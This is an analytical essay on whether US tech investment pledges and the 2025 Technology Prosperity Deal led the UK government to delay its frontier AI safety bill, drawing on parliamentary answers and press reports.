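Lindblom's work drew heavy criticism, particularly from pluralists such as David Vogel, who saw business as one interest group among many. *The Structural Power of Business* (2016) describes how later writers tried to answer this criticism by also considering the people involved and their ideas about how an economy should work. Business often loses political battles, which was an obvious problem for the early theory. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, noted that scholars had struggled to reconcile these defeats with the state's supposed dependence on capital.

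Culpepper's own version is more modest, since he does not think structural power works automatically or determines the outcome. This is easier to believe, but it can also become too easy to defend, because a supporter can say that structural power stopped any law that fails and had limits whenever a law passes.

Structural power can work without threats, so finding no threat is not good evidence against it, though it isn't evidence for it either. A minister who says nothing about an AI law for a year may fear losing investment, but may also be busy with other bills, unsure what to put in this one, or no longer convinced that Britain needs it. Officials may even hold back because they want British and American rules to match, so that companies don't have to comply twice. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside.

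Governments also have a reason not to disclose that they changed a policy to appease foreign investors, because admitting it would risk their reputation. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, a study of regulatory chill in Canada, points out that information about such decisions is typically not public. The researchers therefore interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials in ministries responsible for the environment or trade. Such interviews can show why officials changed a proposal, though people may misremember their motives or make them sound better than they were.

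Even where the officials have not commented, we can compare what happened with what we would expect if foreign investment were holding back the law.

### Six predictions

1. The bill slows after 18 September 2025. The deal raised V and T, so work on the law should lose pace after the signing. If the bill had already stalled, the deal cannot have caused the stall. A crowded parliamentary timetable could also slow the bill, so a delay after the signing would be only weak support.

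2. Ministers cite investment or Washington as a reason for holding back. Internal documents or a former minister's account would be the best evidence. A public statement is worth less, because a minister who dislikes the law for other reasons may find investment a convenient excuse. For the reasons IISD gives, the absence of such statements should count only slightly against the claim.

3. Companies tie their pledges to AI rules. An explicit condition would be strong evidence of a capital strike. If no company set one, open bargaining becomes less likely, but ministers could still have feared a reaction that nobody had threatened.

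4. Washington lists frontier AI rules among its demands. Silence is more informative here, because Britain can hardly make a concession without knowing what the United States wants. If American officials complain openly about other British rules but never mention frontier AI, q was probably low. It may have been low only because there was no bill to complain about, however, and a published bill could have changed that.

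5. Ministers' appetite for a law returns when the deal or the pledges falter. They have less to protect once the investment has gone. A temporary pause could have the opposite effect, because ministers who hope to revive the deal have a reason to be careful. The clearest test would be a failure that looked permanent, at a time when no AI incident was also raising B.

6. Places with more AI capital regulate less. A fair comparison has to allow for the size of the market, since companies cannot easily abandon a very large one. It also has to allow for how far the money depends on staying in one place. A government with many AI companies may have more to lose from regulation, but it may also have more expertise, more public concern and companies that would find it hard to leave.

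## What did American firms pledge, and what has been built?

During Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, the British government announced totals of £31 billion for technology and £150 billion for American investment of every kind. The totals overlap, and both include running costs, imported chips and plans that firms had already announced, as well as new buildings. By late 2026 Google had opened a data centre and Microsoft had been building in South Wales and elsewhere, but OpenAI had paused its project and Microsoft had pulled out of a planned supercomputer site in Essex. No firm had publicly blamed a frontier AI law, although OpenAI had blamed "regulation".

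### The £31 billion

Ministers itemised the technology total on 16 September 2025, in the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*.

| Firm | Sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | Four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure and its running costs, including a supercomputer with the British firm Nscale |
| Google | £5bn | Two years | Buildings and equipment, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
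| CoreWeave, a cloud company | £1.5bn | Not stated | Data-centre capacity and operations, partly in Scotland |
| Salesforce, a software company | £1.4bn | To 2030 | Its British business |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1bn | Not stated | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock, an asset manager | £0.5bn | Not stated | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £0.04bn | Two years | A larger London headquarters |
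| Nvidia | None given | Not stated | 120,000 processors placed with partners, and money for start-ups |
| OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale | None given | Not stated | Stargate UK, a British version of OpenAI's American data-centre programme |

The sums add up to about £31.4 billion, which suggests that the £31 billion total includes nothing for Nvidia or Stargate UK. RUSI's researchers put Nvidia's investment at £11 billion. Much of that was probably the value of processors that Microsoft, Nscale and others would buy, so adding it would count some chips twice. When OpenAI later paused Stargate UK, TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, attributed the whole £31 billion to that project. Ministers called the £31 billion American money, though it included a pledge from AI Pathfinder, which is British.

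Some of the plans were older than the visit. CoreWeave had already pledged £1 billion, and Salesforce was extending a five-year plan from 2023. Google announced the opening of its data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire as part of its £5 billion, but it must have started building long before. Microsoft's pledge came on top of its earlier commitments, according to Tech Policy Press' *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy*. But the supercomputer in that pledge, planned for Loughton in Essex, was also part of the $2.5 billion programme Nscale had announced in January 2025, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. Ministers announced the same site twice in eight months. There is no public breakdown of Microsoft's figure to show whether ministers also counted the same money twice.

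Much of the spending will go abroad. Nscale and CoreWeave both indicated to the Guardian, in an article excerpted in Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, that a large part of their investment would consist of Nvidia chips, which they would install in British data centres and rent out, partly to American technology companies. Britain gains computing power, but most of the purchase price goes to Nvidia and its suppliers. The same must be true of part of Microsoft's £22 billion.

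### The £150 billion

The UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit* gave the larger total a day later. That total includes the pledges of Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Salesforce, Scale AI and BlackRock, so the two totals overlap and can't be added together.

Blackstone, an American private equity firm, accounts for £90 billion of the pledged total, spread over ten years. The government left out a further £10 billion that Blackstone had already promised for a data centre at Blyth in Northumberland. The £90 billion may not all have been new, because Blackstone had said in June that it would spend £370 billion across Europe over the same ten years, as Rainbow Radio (2025) reported. The firm was "aiming" to invest the £90 billion in British assets, which could include buying existing companies or warehouses rather than building new ones.

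Other entries rest on an even looser definition of investment. The property company Prologis counted the £3.9 billion its projects are expected to be worth when finished. The oil company Phillips 66 listed what it already spends each year on maintaining and improving a refinery on the Humber.

Money was also going from Britain to the United States. The drug company GSK pledged nearly £22 billion for the United States over five years, about as much as Microsoft had pledged for Britain. The government expected British public bodies to spend £60 billion with American companies over five years, around £50 billion of it with technology and defence firms. This makes the British state a large customer of some of the companies whose investment it wants, which gives it some bargaining power.

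### The money in proportion

The yearly amount is a better guide to the economic weight of the £31 billion than the total.

- Microsoft: £22bn ÷ 4 = £5.5bn a year
- Google: £5bn ÷ 2 = £2.5bn a year
- Salesforce and Scale AI together: about £0.3bn a year
- CoreWeave, AI Pathfinder and BlackRock: £3bn with no stated period, or £0.75bn a year if they spend it over four years

The pledges come to about £9 billion a year for the first two years and about £6.5 billion a year after Google's pledge runs out. British GDP is roughly £3 trillion a year, and business investment is roughly a tenth of that. In the first two years, the pledges therefore equal about 0.3% of GDP and 3% of business investment.

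Both percentages are probably too high. Running costs are not investment, some of the spending would have happened anyway, and imported chips add nothing to GDP when a company buys them. If half the money went on imports, which is only a guess, the direct boost to demand in Britain would be about 0.15% of GDP. That would still help a slow-growing economy, but losing it would not cause the kind of slump Lindblom thought governments feared. Planned public spending with American technology and defence firms is about £10 billion a year, slightly more than all the technology pledges.

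The government expected the £150 billion to create more than 7,600 jobs, or nearly £20 million per job. Most of those jobs have little to do with data centres. Amentum, an engineering company with a large nuclear business, promised more than 3,000 for £150 million, or about £50,000 each, and Bank of America promised up to 1,000 in Belfast. Together, these two companies account for over half the jobs.

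The Loughton data centre would have cost about £2 billion and created 250 permanent jobs, or £8 million per job. Construction temporarily employs more people, and Microsoft (2025) expected its new British data centres to need 1,470 workers at the peak. Google projected 8,250 jobs a year at British businesses, but the government did not say how many would be permanent.

V in the minister's calculation was therefore mostly political, and a politician can lose it as soon as a journalist visits the site.

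### What the firms had built

Google's data centre at Waltham Cross is the clearest example of a finished building. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it was building in London, the South East and Wales. According to its *UK Supply Chain Analysis Report* (2026), local construction firms worked on its site at Newport in South Wales, and £30 million went on groundworks from the neighbouring area of Rhondda Cynon Taf. Microsoft has an interest in making its local spending look good, but it is unlikely to have invented the groundworks.

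A Guardian investigation in March 2026 found much less at other projects. It concluded that the government's AI drive rested partly on "phantom investments", according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Revealed*. For the two data centres that CoreWeave and the government had promised in 2024, CoreWeave had rented space in existing buildings and filled it with Nvidia chips, according to a summary by the Arabic-language news site Arab48, *Investigation* (2026). At Loughton, where Nscale was to build Britain's largest AI supercomputer, the reporters found a scaffolding yard. The land registry did not yet list Nscale as the owner. The government had earlier described Nscale's £1.9 billion investment as signed, but now said there was no contract, only an intention to commit capital.

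Narayan, the AI minister, replied that critics had misunderstood the figures. In City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*, he said nobody was claiming that £68 billion of data centres were already operating, and described the sum as a pipeline of projects at different stages. He pointed to working data centres in Lancashire and construction in the North East. This is a fair point about construction, which takes years, but a weaker defence of the press releases, in which the government wrote that £31 billion had been "injected into the UK today".

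#### Loughton

The Loughton project went ahead after the investigation but later failed for lack of electricity. Nscale already had planning permission for a data centre there but wanted a larger and more powerful one. Eastern Eye reported that Loughton Town Council asked for proof that the project would not strain the local grid or raise bills for homes and businesses. The town council was also worried about water, and residents and councillors objected. The planning authority approved the larger building anyway. According to the trade publication Capacity, its officers took note of a letter from Lord Stockwood, whom Starmer had made investment minister.

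In July 2026, Pratty's *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) reported that the 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. By October the local network operator had reportedly told Nscale that it would not have enough power until the early to mid-2030s, and Microsoft withdrew as the site's only announced customer. Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal, and Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center*, 2026). Microsoft told ITPro that the decision concerned "a single site". Nscale said that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

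The power shortage extends far beyond Essex. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* cited a Financial Times count of 315 data-centre projects waiting for grid connections. Their combined requests totalled 73 gigawatts, compared with national peak demand of about 45 gigawatts. Many of the applications are probably speculative, and the energy regulator Ofgem has proposed charging data-centre developers when they accept a connection offer.

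#### Stargate UK

OpenAI committed to very little. Nscale announced in September 2025 that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of (consider renting) up to 8,000 Nvidia processors in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Nscale named only one site, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside. In April 2026 Computer Weekly found no planning applications for new data-centre capacity there and no construction (*OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*).

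OpenAI announced on 9 April that it was pausing Stargate UK. It had not rented the processors, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

Arab48's *Doubts surround OpenAI's announced investments in the Stargate project* (2026) summarises documents that the Guardian obtained under freedom of information law, which showed that neither OpenAI nor Nscale had met the local authorities responsible for the site. Nvidia had visited, but only in February 2026. People familiar with the project told the Guardian that the British government had approached OpenAI and Nscale before Trump's visit because it wanted a large announcement. If that is right, ministers sought the announcement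 themselves rather than just taking credit for a commercial decision, and OpenAI could then withdraw and lose almost nothing.

The Guardian also examined the government's figure of £30 billion in potential investment for the North East growth zone. It included £20 billion that no investor had committed. The technology department said this was its estimate of the cost of completing and running a 1.1-gigawatt data centre. The remaining £10 billion matches Blackstone's plan for Blyth. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption objected that local people might think the £20 billion was on its way to them. The government replied that it was still developing the zone and expected more than 400 megawatts to be available in 2028.

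#### Other sites

AI Pathfinder raised more than £100 million from investors, but *Michael Dell, Lord Johnson and the ‘gun to the head’ meeting* (Hunt, 2026) reported in July that its £15 billion AI project had ended. A Guardian investigation, cited in Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026), reported that an £8.2 billion datacentre development in rural Scotland had misrepresented its plans to bring in as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. In April, the growth zones at Culham and in North Wales still had no private investment partners.

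Alexander's *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (2026) mapped the whole sector in October and found much of the existing capacity unused. She also expected most new capacity to bypass local planning. By then the government had published a voluntary covenant that "encourages" operators to help lower electricity bills and invest in nearby communities. Ministers who override local objections to a data centre take a further political risk, because if the tenant leaves, they have to explain themselves to residents as well as to the opposition.

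### Agreements with the AI developers

The UK government had also signed memoranda with individual AI companies before the state visit, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's contained "non-binding commitments to explore" how the government and businesses could use advanced models, and how to deliver the infrastructure in the Action Plan. Google's arrangements focused more on research. Google DeepMind already worked with the UK Atomic Energy Authority on fusion, and in September 2025 it agreed to advise the UK and US governments on how scientists could use AI.

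These agreements gave ministers a second reason to stay on good terms with companies that the AI bill would regulate, because they now wanted those companies' products in public services as well as their money in data centres. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was still carrying out its commitments to bring frontier AI into public services, even though it had paused Stargate UK. OpenAI was also hiring in London, its largest research hub outside the United States. It had commercial reasons to stay in Britain whether or not it built anything there, which fits Culpepper's view that firms and governments depend on each other.

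These memoranda created a risk that civil servants and ministers would find it awkward to threaten a supplier with fines while asking for its help. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

### Did any firm object to AI safety rules?

If the AI bill was worrying investors, some would likely have made their pledges conditional on there being no bill, or cited it when they withdrew. None of the executives the government quoted in September 2025 mentioned AI rules. The withdrawals are better evidence than these quotes, since companies are unlikely to set conditions in a celebratory press release.

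Electricity is the best-supported explanation for the delays. Britain's industrial electricity prices were already the highest in Europe, and the war with Iran had pushed energy costs up further by the time OpenAI paused its project. At Loughton the problem was electricity supply rather than price, and an AI law would not have changed either.

Planning permission did not stop Loughton, despite the objections. At Cobalt Park nobody had applied for any.

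OpenAI paused its UK data centre project, saying it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to CNA's *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs*. It did not specify which regulation it meant. In a fuller explanation to Politico, relayed by Verdict, the company asked for predictable frameworks and mentioned copyright. A few weeks earlier, the British government had dropped a plan to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. The AI bill was meant to make the most powerful models safer, whereas copyright law decides what developers may use to train them, so a complaint about copyright doesn't amount to a complaint about the bill.

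OpenAI could also have had the AI bill in mind. "Predictable frameworks" is a broad phrase, and a company might well dislike waiting for a law that ministers had promised but never published. That would be an argument for settling the rules, and Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, told Computer Weekly that the pause showed the need for clarity and for a British AI bill.

Others doubted that regulation of any kind was the real reason. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called that explanation "laughable" because OpenAI faced similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought the concerns were genuine but suspected that OpenAI was also cutting its risks before a stock-market listing. He said OpenAI might also be using the pause to press the government for more support. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* linked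 the pause to a change of strategy, noting that OpenAI was not planning to expand its main Stargate site in Texas either.

If McCluggage was right about the pressure, the pause was a mild capital strike over copyright, of the kind Young and colleagues described. It would have shown ministers that a frontier developer was prepared to hold back a project while complaining about British rules. They could reasonably have raised their estimate of p, the chance that an AI law would lose them investment. But the pause came in April 2026, too late to explain why there was no AI bill in 2024 or 2025.

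Ministers may have believed in the danger earlier. Tom's Hardware's *UK cosies up to big tech*, a report on the September 2025 pledges, said the government hoped that a lighter approach to AI legislation and planning would attract companies that stricter European rules might deter. This is better evidence of regulatory chill than anything the companies said, because chill depends on what ministers expect. But it doesn't show that they held back the AI bill for that reason, since a government can pass a law much narrower than the European Union's and still hope to look more attractive than the EU.

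Frontier developers may also have had less leverage over Britain than the headlines implied. Ministers had acknowledged that the country was unlikely to become a leading location for the large data centres that train frontier models, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. British data centres would then mostly run finished models for customers, and developers would have few training sites to withhold.

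A smaller pledge in October 2026 fits this reading. Three days after Narayan announced plans for rules on AI incidents, Koopman (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* that Nvidia was putting $250 million into British AI safety research. Nvidia probably decided this before the announcement, and as a chip supplier it has less to fear than OpenAI from duties on model developers. But the prospect of new rules did not make it withdraw.

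## Did the AI bill slow down because of the deal?

When Starmer and Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, the AI bill was already almost nine months late, and Peter Kyle had put it off until the next session of Parliament. The signing cannot have caused those delays, but the prospect of a deal might have, because ministers had courted investors from their first months in office and had negotiated with Washington over tariffs in the spring. After the signing, ministers stopped saying there would be a bill.

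| Date | Who spoke | When the bill would come |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Kyle | Within a year |
| February 2025 | Labour sources, anonymously | Not before the summer of 2025 |
| June 2025 | Kyle | In the next session, probably from May 2026 |
| July 2025 | Feryal Clark, a junior minister | No date, but the government "will bring forward" legislation |
| November 2025 | A minister in the House of Lords | No date for "any such Bill" |
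| January 2026 | Narayan | No comment on future sessions |

### The bill that Kyle described

On 26 July 2024, days after the King's Speech promised AI legislation, Kyle said he was still committed to it, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). The bill was originally expected at the end of that year, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that Kyle was a little more cautious in November, when he promised the law within the next year.

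He gave his fullest account of the bill at a hearing with MPs on 3 December, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He wanted to put the existing voluntary code into law without changing it. He also wanted to make the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, an arm's-length body that no minister could interfere with. He doubted that anyone in the room could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code. But he assured the companies more than once that he was "not disrupting the regulatory level".

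The commitments were not very demanding. According to Jackson, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed in November 2023 to submit frontier models for government safety tests before release, and the bill would have made that agreement binding. This would still have reduced their freedom somewhat, but an investor who had read Kyle's evidence would have had little reason to cancel a data centre because of it.

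Kyle was also courting investors by then. He told the same hearing that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged at the government's investment summit was directly related to AI, and he complained that burdensome regulation was driving people away from Britain. He evidently thought he could attract investment and still pass the bill. Trump had won the US presidential election four weeks earlier, but nothing Kyle told the committee suggested that this had changed his plans.

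No draft bill had appeared by the end of 2024. In a written answer on 15 January 2025, the government said it still intended to introduce binding requirements and give the institute a permanent footing (UK Parliament, 2025). Trump took office five days later. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that fear of a backlash from the new administration had delayed the bill "repeatedly", which may include the missed 2024 deadline. This is possible, since ministers had known the US election result since November. But at the end of 2024 they had been in office for less than six months, and they may not have had a text ready.

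### Paris and the Guardian's sources

In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. JD Vance, the US vice-president, used his speech there to attack Europe's "excessive regulation", and Starmer did not attend. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. This objection differed from Vance's, and a government that wanted tougher language on security could have made it regardless of what Washington wanted. The declaration also imposed no legal duties, so Britain could have refused to sign it and still passed the AI bill. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about the bill, although it put Britain on the American side of a public disagreement about AI.

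Later that month the Guardian, citing anonymous sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources, who said that the bill, once due before Christmas, would not come until the summer at the earliest. It added that ministers were hesitant to do anything that might discourage AI investment, particularly by American firms. TechMarketView (2025) later attributed the delay to worries that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies and that closer scrutiny of American firms could harm relations with the US government.

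Both risks in the minister's calculation, lost investment and American retaliation, therefore appear in accounts of a decision taken seven months before the deal. These accounts are the best available evidence that fear of an American reaction held back the bill. But the evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because the trade press and the law firms seem mostly to have repeated the Guardian. The "Labour sources" may also have been backbenchers or advisers who heard the reason second-hand, and anyone annoyed about the delay would have had an interest in blaming Trump.

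Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the same suspicion under her own name, though she did not claim to know whether it was true. Jackson reported that she had understood the bill to be "coming soon". Her committee had since asked Patrick Vallance, the science minister, whether the bill had not appeared because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised European regulation.

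Jackson cited a Microsoft report estimating that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cost more than £150 billion. A duty on nine developers to submit their models for testing would not have caused nearly that long a delay, so the figure has little bearing on Kyle's bill. Ministers who heard such figures from industry may not have realised this.

### A wider bill, a year later

In June 2025 Kyle announced he would introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, the bill would cover copyright as well as safety, and the session might not begin until May 2026. The following month Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) concluded that there would be no British AI legislation any time soon.

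Kyle's decision to widen the bill does not fit well with a fear of upsetting American firms. The narrow bill would have made nine companies keep a promise they had already made, while the wider one would also have dealt with copyright, which AI developers were fighting hard over. A minister who mainly wanted to reassure these firms would have kept the bill small or dropped it. Kyle may have had domestic reasons for widening it, including the copyright dispute itself. He may also have found it easier to announce a bigger bill for next year than to admit he had no bill for this year.

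The tariff talks do not explain the timing very well either. Britain and the United States had agreed the Economic Prosperity Deal only a month before, so if ministers had been holding the bill back until they had a trade agreement, June would have been a good time to publish it. Steel, medicines and digital trade were still unsettled, but if that was a reason to wait, ministers would have had to wait for as long as the two countries had anything left to negotiate.

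Outsiders already suspected that the motive was money. In the New Statesman that month, two academics, Jirotka and Grieman (2025), wrote that the government's hesitancy seemed to come from "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". This was their impression of the government's conduct, formed three months before the deal.

Ministers said publicly that the bill was still coming. Chris Bryant, the telecoms minister, told MPs on 25 June that the government would introduce legislative proposals as soon as it had some, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reproduces the official record. When the department was asked on 30 June whether it would make pre-release testing compulsory, Clark replied on 8 July that it would bring forward AI legislation to "deliver on our manifesto commitment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She did not say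 whether the legislation would include testing.

Peers pressed harder on 21 July, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. One said Google had promised to publish a safety card with each frontier model but had released Gemini 2.5 in March without one. The minister answered by describing AISI's work with the companies. He said the government was preparing a consultation on the bill and that "it would be very wrong to try to rush this".

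He also called AI a global issue that Britain had to deal with alongside colleagues in the United States and the European Union. Before the deal, this was perhaps the closest any minister came in public to naming American policy as a reason for taking time. But the EU already had a much stricter law than anything Labour was proposing, so wanting to work with both did not clearly imply lighter rules.

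Kendall replaced Kyle about two weeks before the signing. Her opening statement at her first Commons questions on 10 September, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*, was about jobs, public services and online safety. It is too short to show what she thought of the AI bill, but it does show that she was willing to regulate American technology firms. She had just strengthened the law to make social media companies stop self-harm material from appearing in the first place, in the week before a state visit at which the government hoped to announce large American investments.

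### The autumn after the signing

On 20 October, a month after the signing, Narayan wrote in answer to a question about AI governance, published by Parallel Parliament, that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Kyle had told MPs much the same in December 2024 while promising to legislate, so Narayan's reply was not necessarily a retreat from the AI bill. Kyle meant the bill to be an exception for frontier models, and Narayan's word "most" still allowed for such an exception.

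Ministers' language about the bill itself changed more clearly. In July the government was preparing a consultation. On 17 November, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), a minister told the Lords she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", and promised to keep Parliament updated on "any consultations". Asked for a timetable in January, Narayan replied that the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

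Governments of every party use that wording, and because a King's Speech was due in the spring, these ministers would probably have used it whatever they intended. Bryant had not given a date in June either. But Clark did write in July that the government would legislate, and neither of the later answers included that statement.

The consultation never appeared. The peer behind a private member's bill on AI recalled in Computer Weekly that the government had announced one for late autumn. The government did ask for evidence between 21 October and 7 January, but on the AI Growth Lab, a plan to let companies try out AI products in live markets under close supervision. Officials therefore had time to consult on AI that autumn, and they used it for a scheme to help products reach customers. On 26 January a Liberal Democrat peer complained that neither the promised consultation nor a draft law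 had appeared in 18 months (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*).

By then more than 100 parliamentarians had called for binding rules. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported in December that Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, helped lead the appeal. The campaign group ControlAI had organised it and wanted Starmer to resist American pressure. The technology department insisted that Britain already regulated AI. Data protection, competition and equality law did apply to AI, but none of them required developers to submit frontier models for testing. According to City AM, the department neither confirmed nor denied that there was American pressure.

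Not all the supporters blamed Washington. The Labour signatory who wrote of "competing priorities" in LabourList did not mention the United States as a cause of the delay. A party loyalist might have omitted it out of tact, or might have known of no such cause.

In December Kendall said that she was "especially worried" about teenagers' use of chatbots, and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act. In an answer on 18 December, published on Parallel Parliament, Narayan wrote that the government would act where existing law was not enough, and mentioned chatbots as a subject for further work. Ministers were still naming new AI rules they might make, but they were now talking about the products children used and much less about the developers' most powerful models.

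### The King's Speech of 2026

On 3 March 2026, Kendall told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that growth came first among her priorities and that she was proud of the five AI Growth Zones (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). When a peer asked about AI governance, she began by praising AISI and its work with companies to find and reduce risks in their models.

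At the same hearing, Lord Drayson, a technology entrepreneur and Labour peer, raised the fear that Britain's dependence on American technology was making it a "vassal state" of the United States. Kendall answered with plans to direct more pension money and public contracts to British companies. She treated dependence as a problem for industrial policy and did not discuss whether it limited the laws Britain could pass.

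The peer writing in Computer Weekly that month listed four areas where the government itself had said Britain needed new primary legislation: frontier AI, copyright, the AI Growth Lab and chatbots. The King's Speech confirmed a plan that would help with the Growth Lab. A parliamentary written answer connects the scheme with the government's Regulating for Growth Bill and says the chancellor had already announced plans to legislate for it. Such a law would make it easier for companies to deploy AI products, but it would not by itself require OpenAI or Google to do anything before releasing a model.

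Ministers then began to cite the new bill when people asked about AI legislation. On 16 July, four days before Starmer left office, a minister told the Lords that the bill would ensure Britain's regulatory environment "drives the growth we need" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He said the government used AISI to understand what the models could do. In May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan had said the government was making sure companies developed AI responsibly through AISI, a larger industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use.

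Kendall did not mention an AI bill either when she described her year to MPs on 8 July. She said she was proudest of her support for British AI companies, the ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in science, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The support for British companies included a £500 million fund, which she said would give Britain "greater leverage and sovereign control". The social media ban came months after the deal and placed a heavy burden on large American platforms, so ministers were still prepared to burden American firms when they thought parents wanted it.

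Work on a frontier AI law may nevertheless have continued inside the government. On 18 September 2026, the Guardian reported that work on compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed in Starmer's last months. If so, the deal did not end that work, because it continued well after September 2025. A government with only a few months left can lose interest in a difficult project without any foreign pressure. There was still no government AI bill under Burnham in September, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted.

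### What ministers said about investment and America

No minister appears to have publicly said that the government delayed the AI bill to please investors or Washington. A minister came closest in the Lords on 17 November, after a peer praised Britain's flexible approach and claimed that the EU's AI Act had deterred investment and contributed to a 20% decline in the formation of AI companies. The minister called this "an extremely good point" and agreed that Britain's approach was designed to bring economic benefits as well as to build trust and safeguard security. She also said that Britain needed to talk to the United States and the EU about AI.

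This is evidence that the government valued light regulation partly for economic reasons. But the peer was criticising the EU's much broader law, and a minister could agree with him and still want duties for nine developers. Ministers in the Lords also tend to be polite about questions.

At the same session another peer said that if there was no bill the following year, it would show the influence of the large technology companies. The minister did not deny that they had influence, but said it would be premature to decide on the nature or timing of legislation before the talks on AI and copyright had finished. In the weeks after the deal, copyright was the most specific reason the government gave publicly for waiting.

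In January 2026, the government was asked more directly whether AI companies had made representations to ministers about the bill's content or timing. Narayan replied on 12 January that the government engaged with many groups, including AI companies, academics and civil society, and referred to the details of ministers' meetings with outside organisations (Parallel Parliament). He did not deny that companies had made representations, but ministers often avoid discussing private meetings. His answer is therefore weak evidence that companies had lobbied against the bill, and no evidence that they had succeeded.

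Explicit denials are just as hard to find. In these statements, Kyle denied that he would raise the level of regulation, Clark in effect denied that the government had dropped the bill, and the department denied that AI was unregulated. None of them was answering the question Onwurah's committee had put to Vallance.

Commentators were less cautious about the motive. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspected a "Washington effect" in which American caution about regulation made other governments less willing to act, and thought it was most visible in Britain. Davé works for Lewis Silkin, whose clients include technology businesses. The explanation does not depend on the Technology Prosperity Deal, because Washington could discourage other governments by making its own policy known.

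Frank Hansen, a left-wing critic writing in the magazine Chartist in autumn 2026, gave the deal a larger role. He thought it had "sealed" Labour's light-touch policy and the Regulating for Growth Bill had replaced the AI bill. But he attributed the policy itself to Starmer's advisers and allies, who had shaped it before the signing.

### Signature or anticipation?

If signing the deal affected the bill, it must have affected the last step, when the bill went from being a year away to having no date. Between July and November 2025, ministers went from saying that they would legislate to talking about "any such Bill". The deal was signed in that period, but the department also got a new secretary of state, the copyright talks began, and the King's Speech came closer. The change in wording can't show which of these mattered, and the change of minister alone could explain it.

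It is more plausible that the government delayed the bill in anticipation of a deal, mainly because of the timing. In mid-January 2025 it still officially intended to introduce binding rules. By the end of February, Trump had taken office, Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris, and three Labour sources were blaming the American administration for the delay. That left the government little time to find other problems with the bill, which Kyle had described confidently in December.

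The later evidence fits that explanation less well. The tariff agreement in May did not bring the bill back, and Kyle widened its scope in June. Ministers also kept tightening the rules for social media companies, which suggests that any fear of an American reaction was either specific to AI or easy to overcome when a law was popular enough. Ministers may have seen frontier AI as a special case because they were asking some of its developers to build data centres. But they also wanted money from Google, whose subsidiary YouTube was covered by the online safety rules.

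A third possibility is that Starmer decided early in 2025 that Britain needed good relations with Trump for many reasons, including defence and Ukraine, and that this decision led both to the deal and to caution over AI. Neither the deal nor the hope of one would then have caused the delay, so cancelling the deal would not have revived the bill. If ministers had instead been waiting for one particular bargain, they would probably have taken up the bill again once they had secured that bargain or given up on it.

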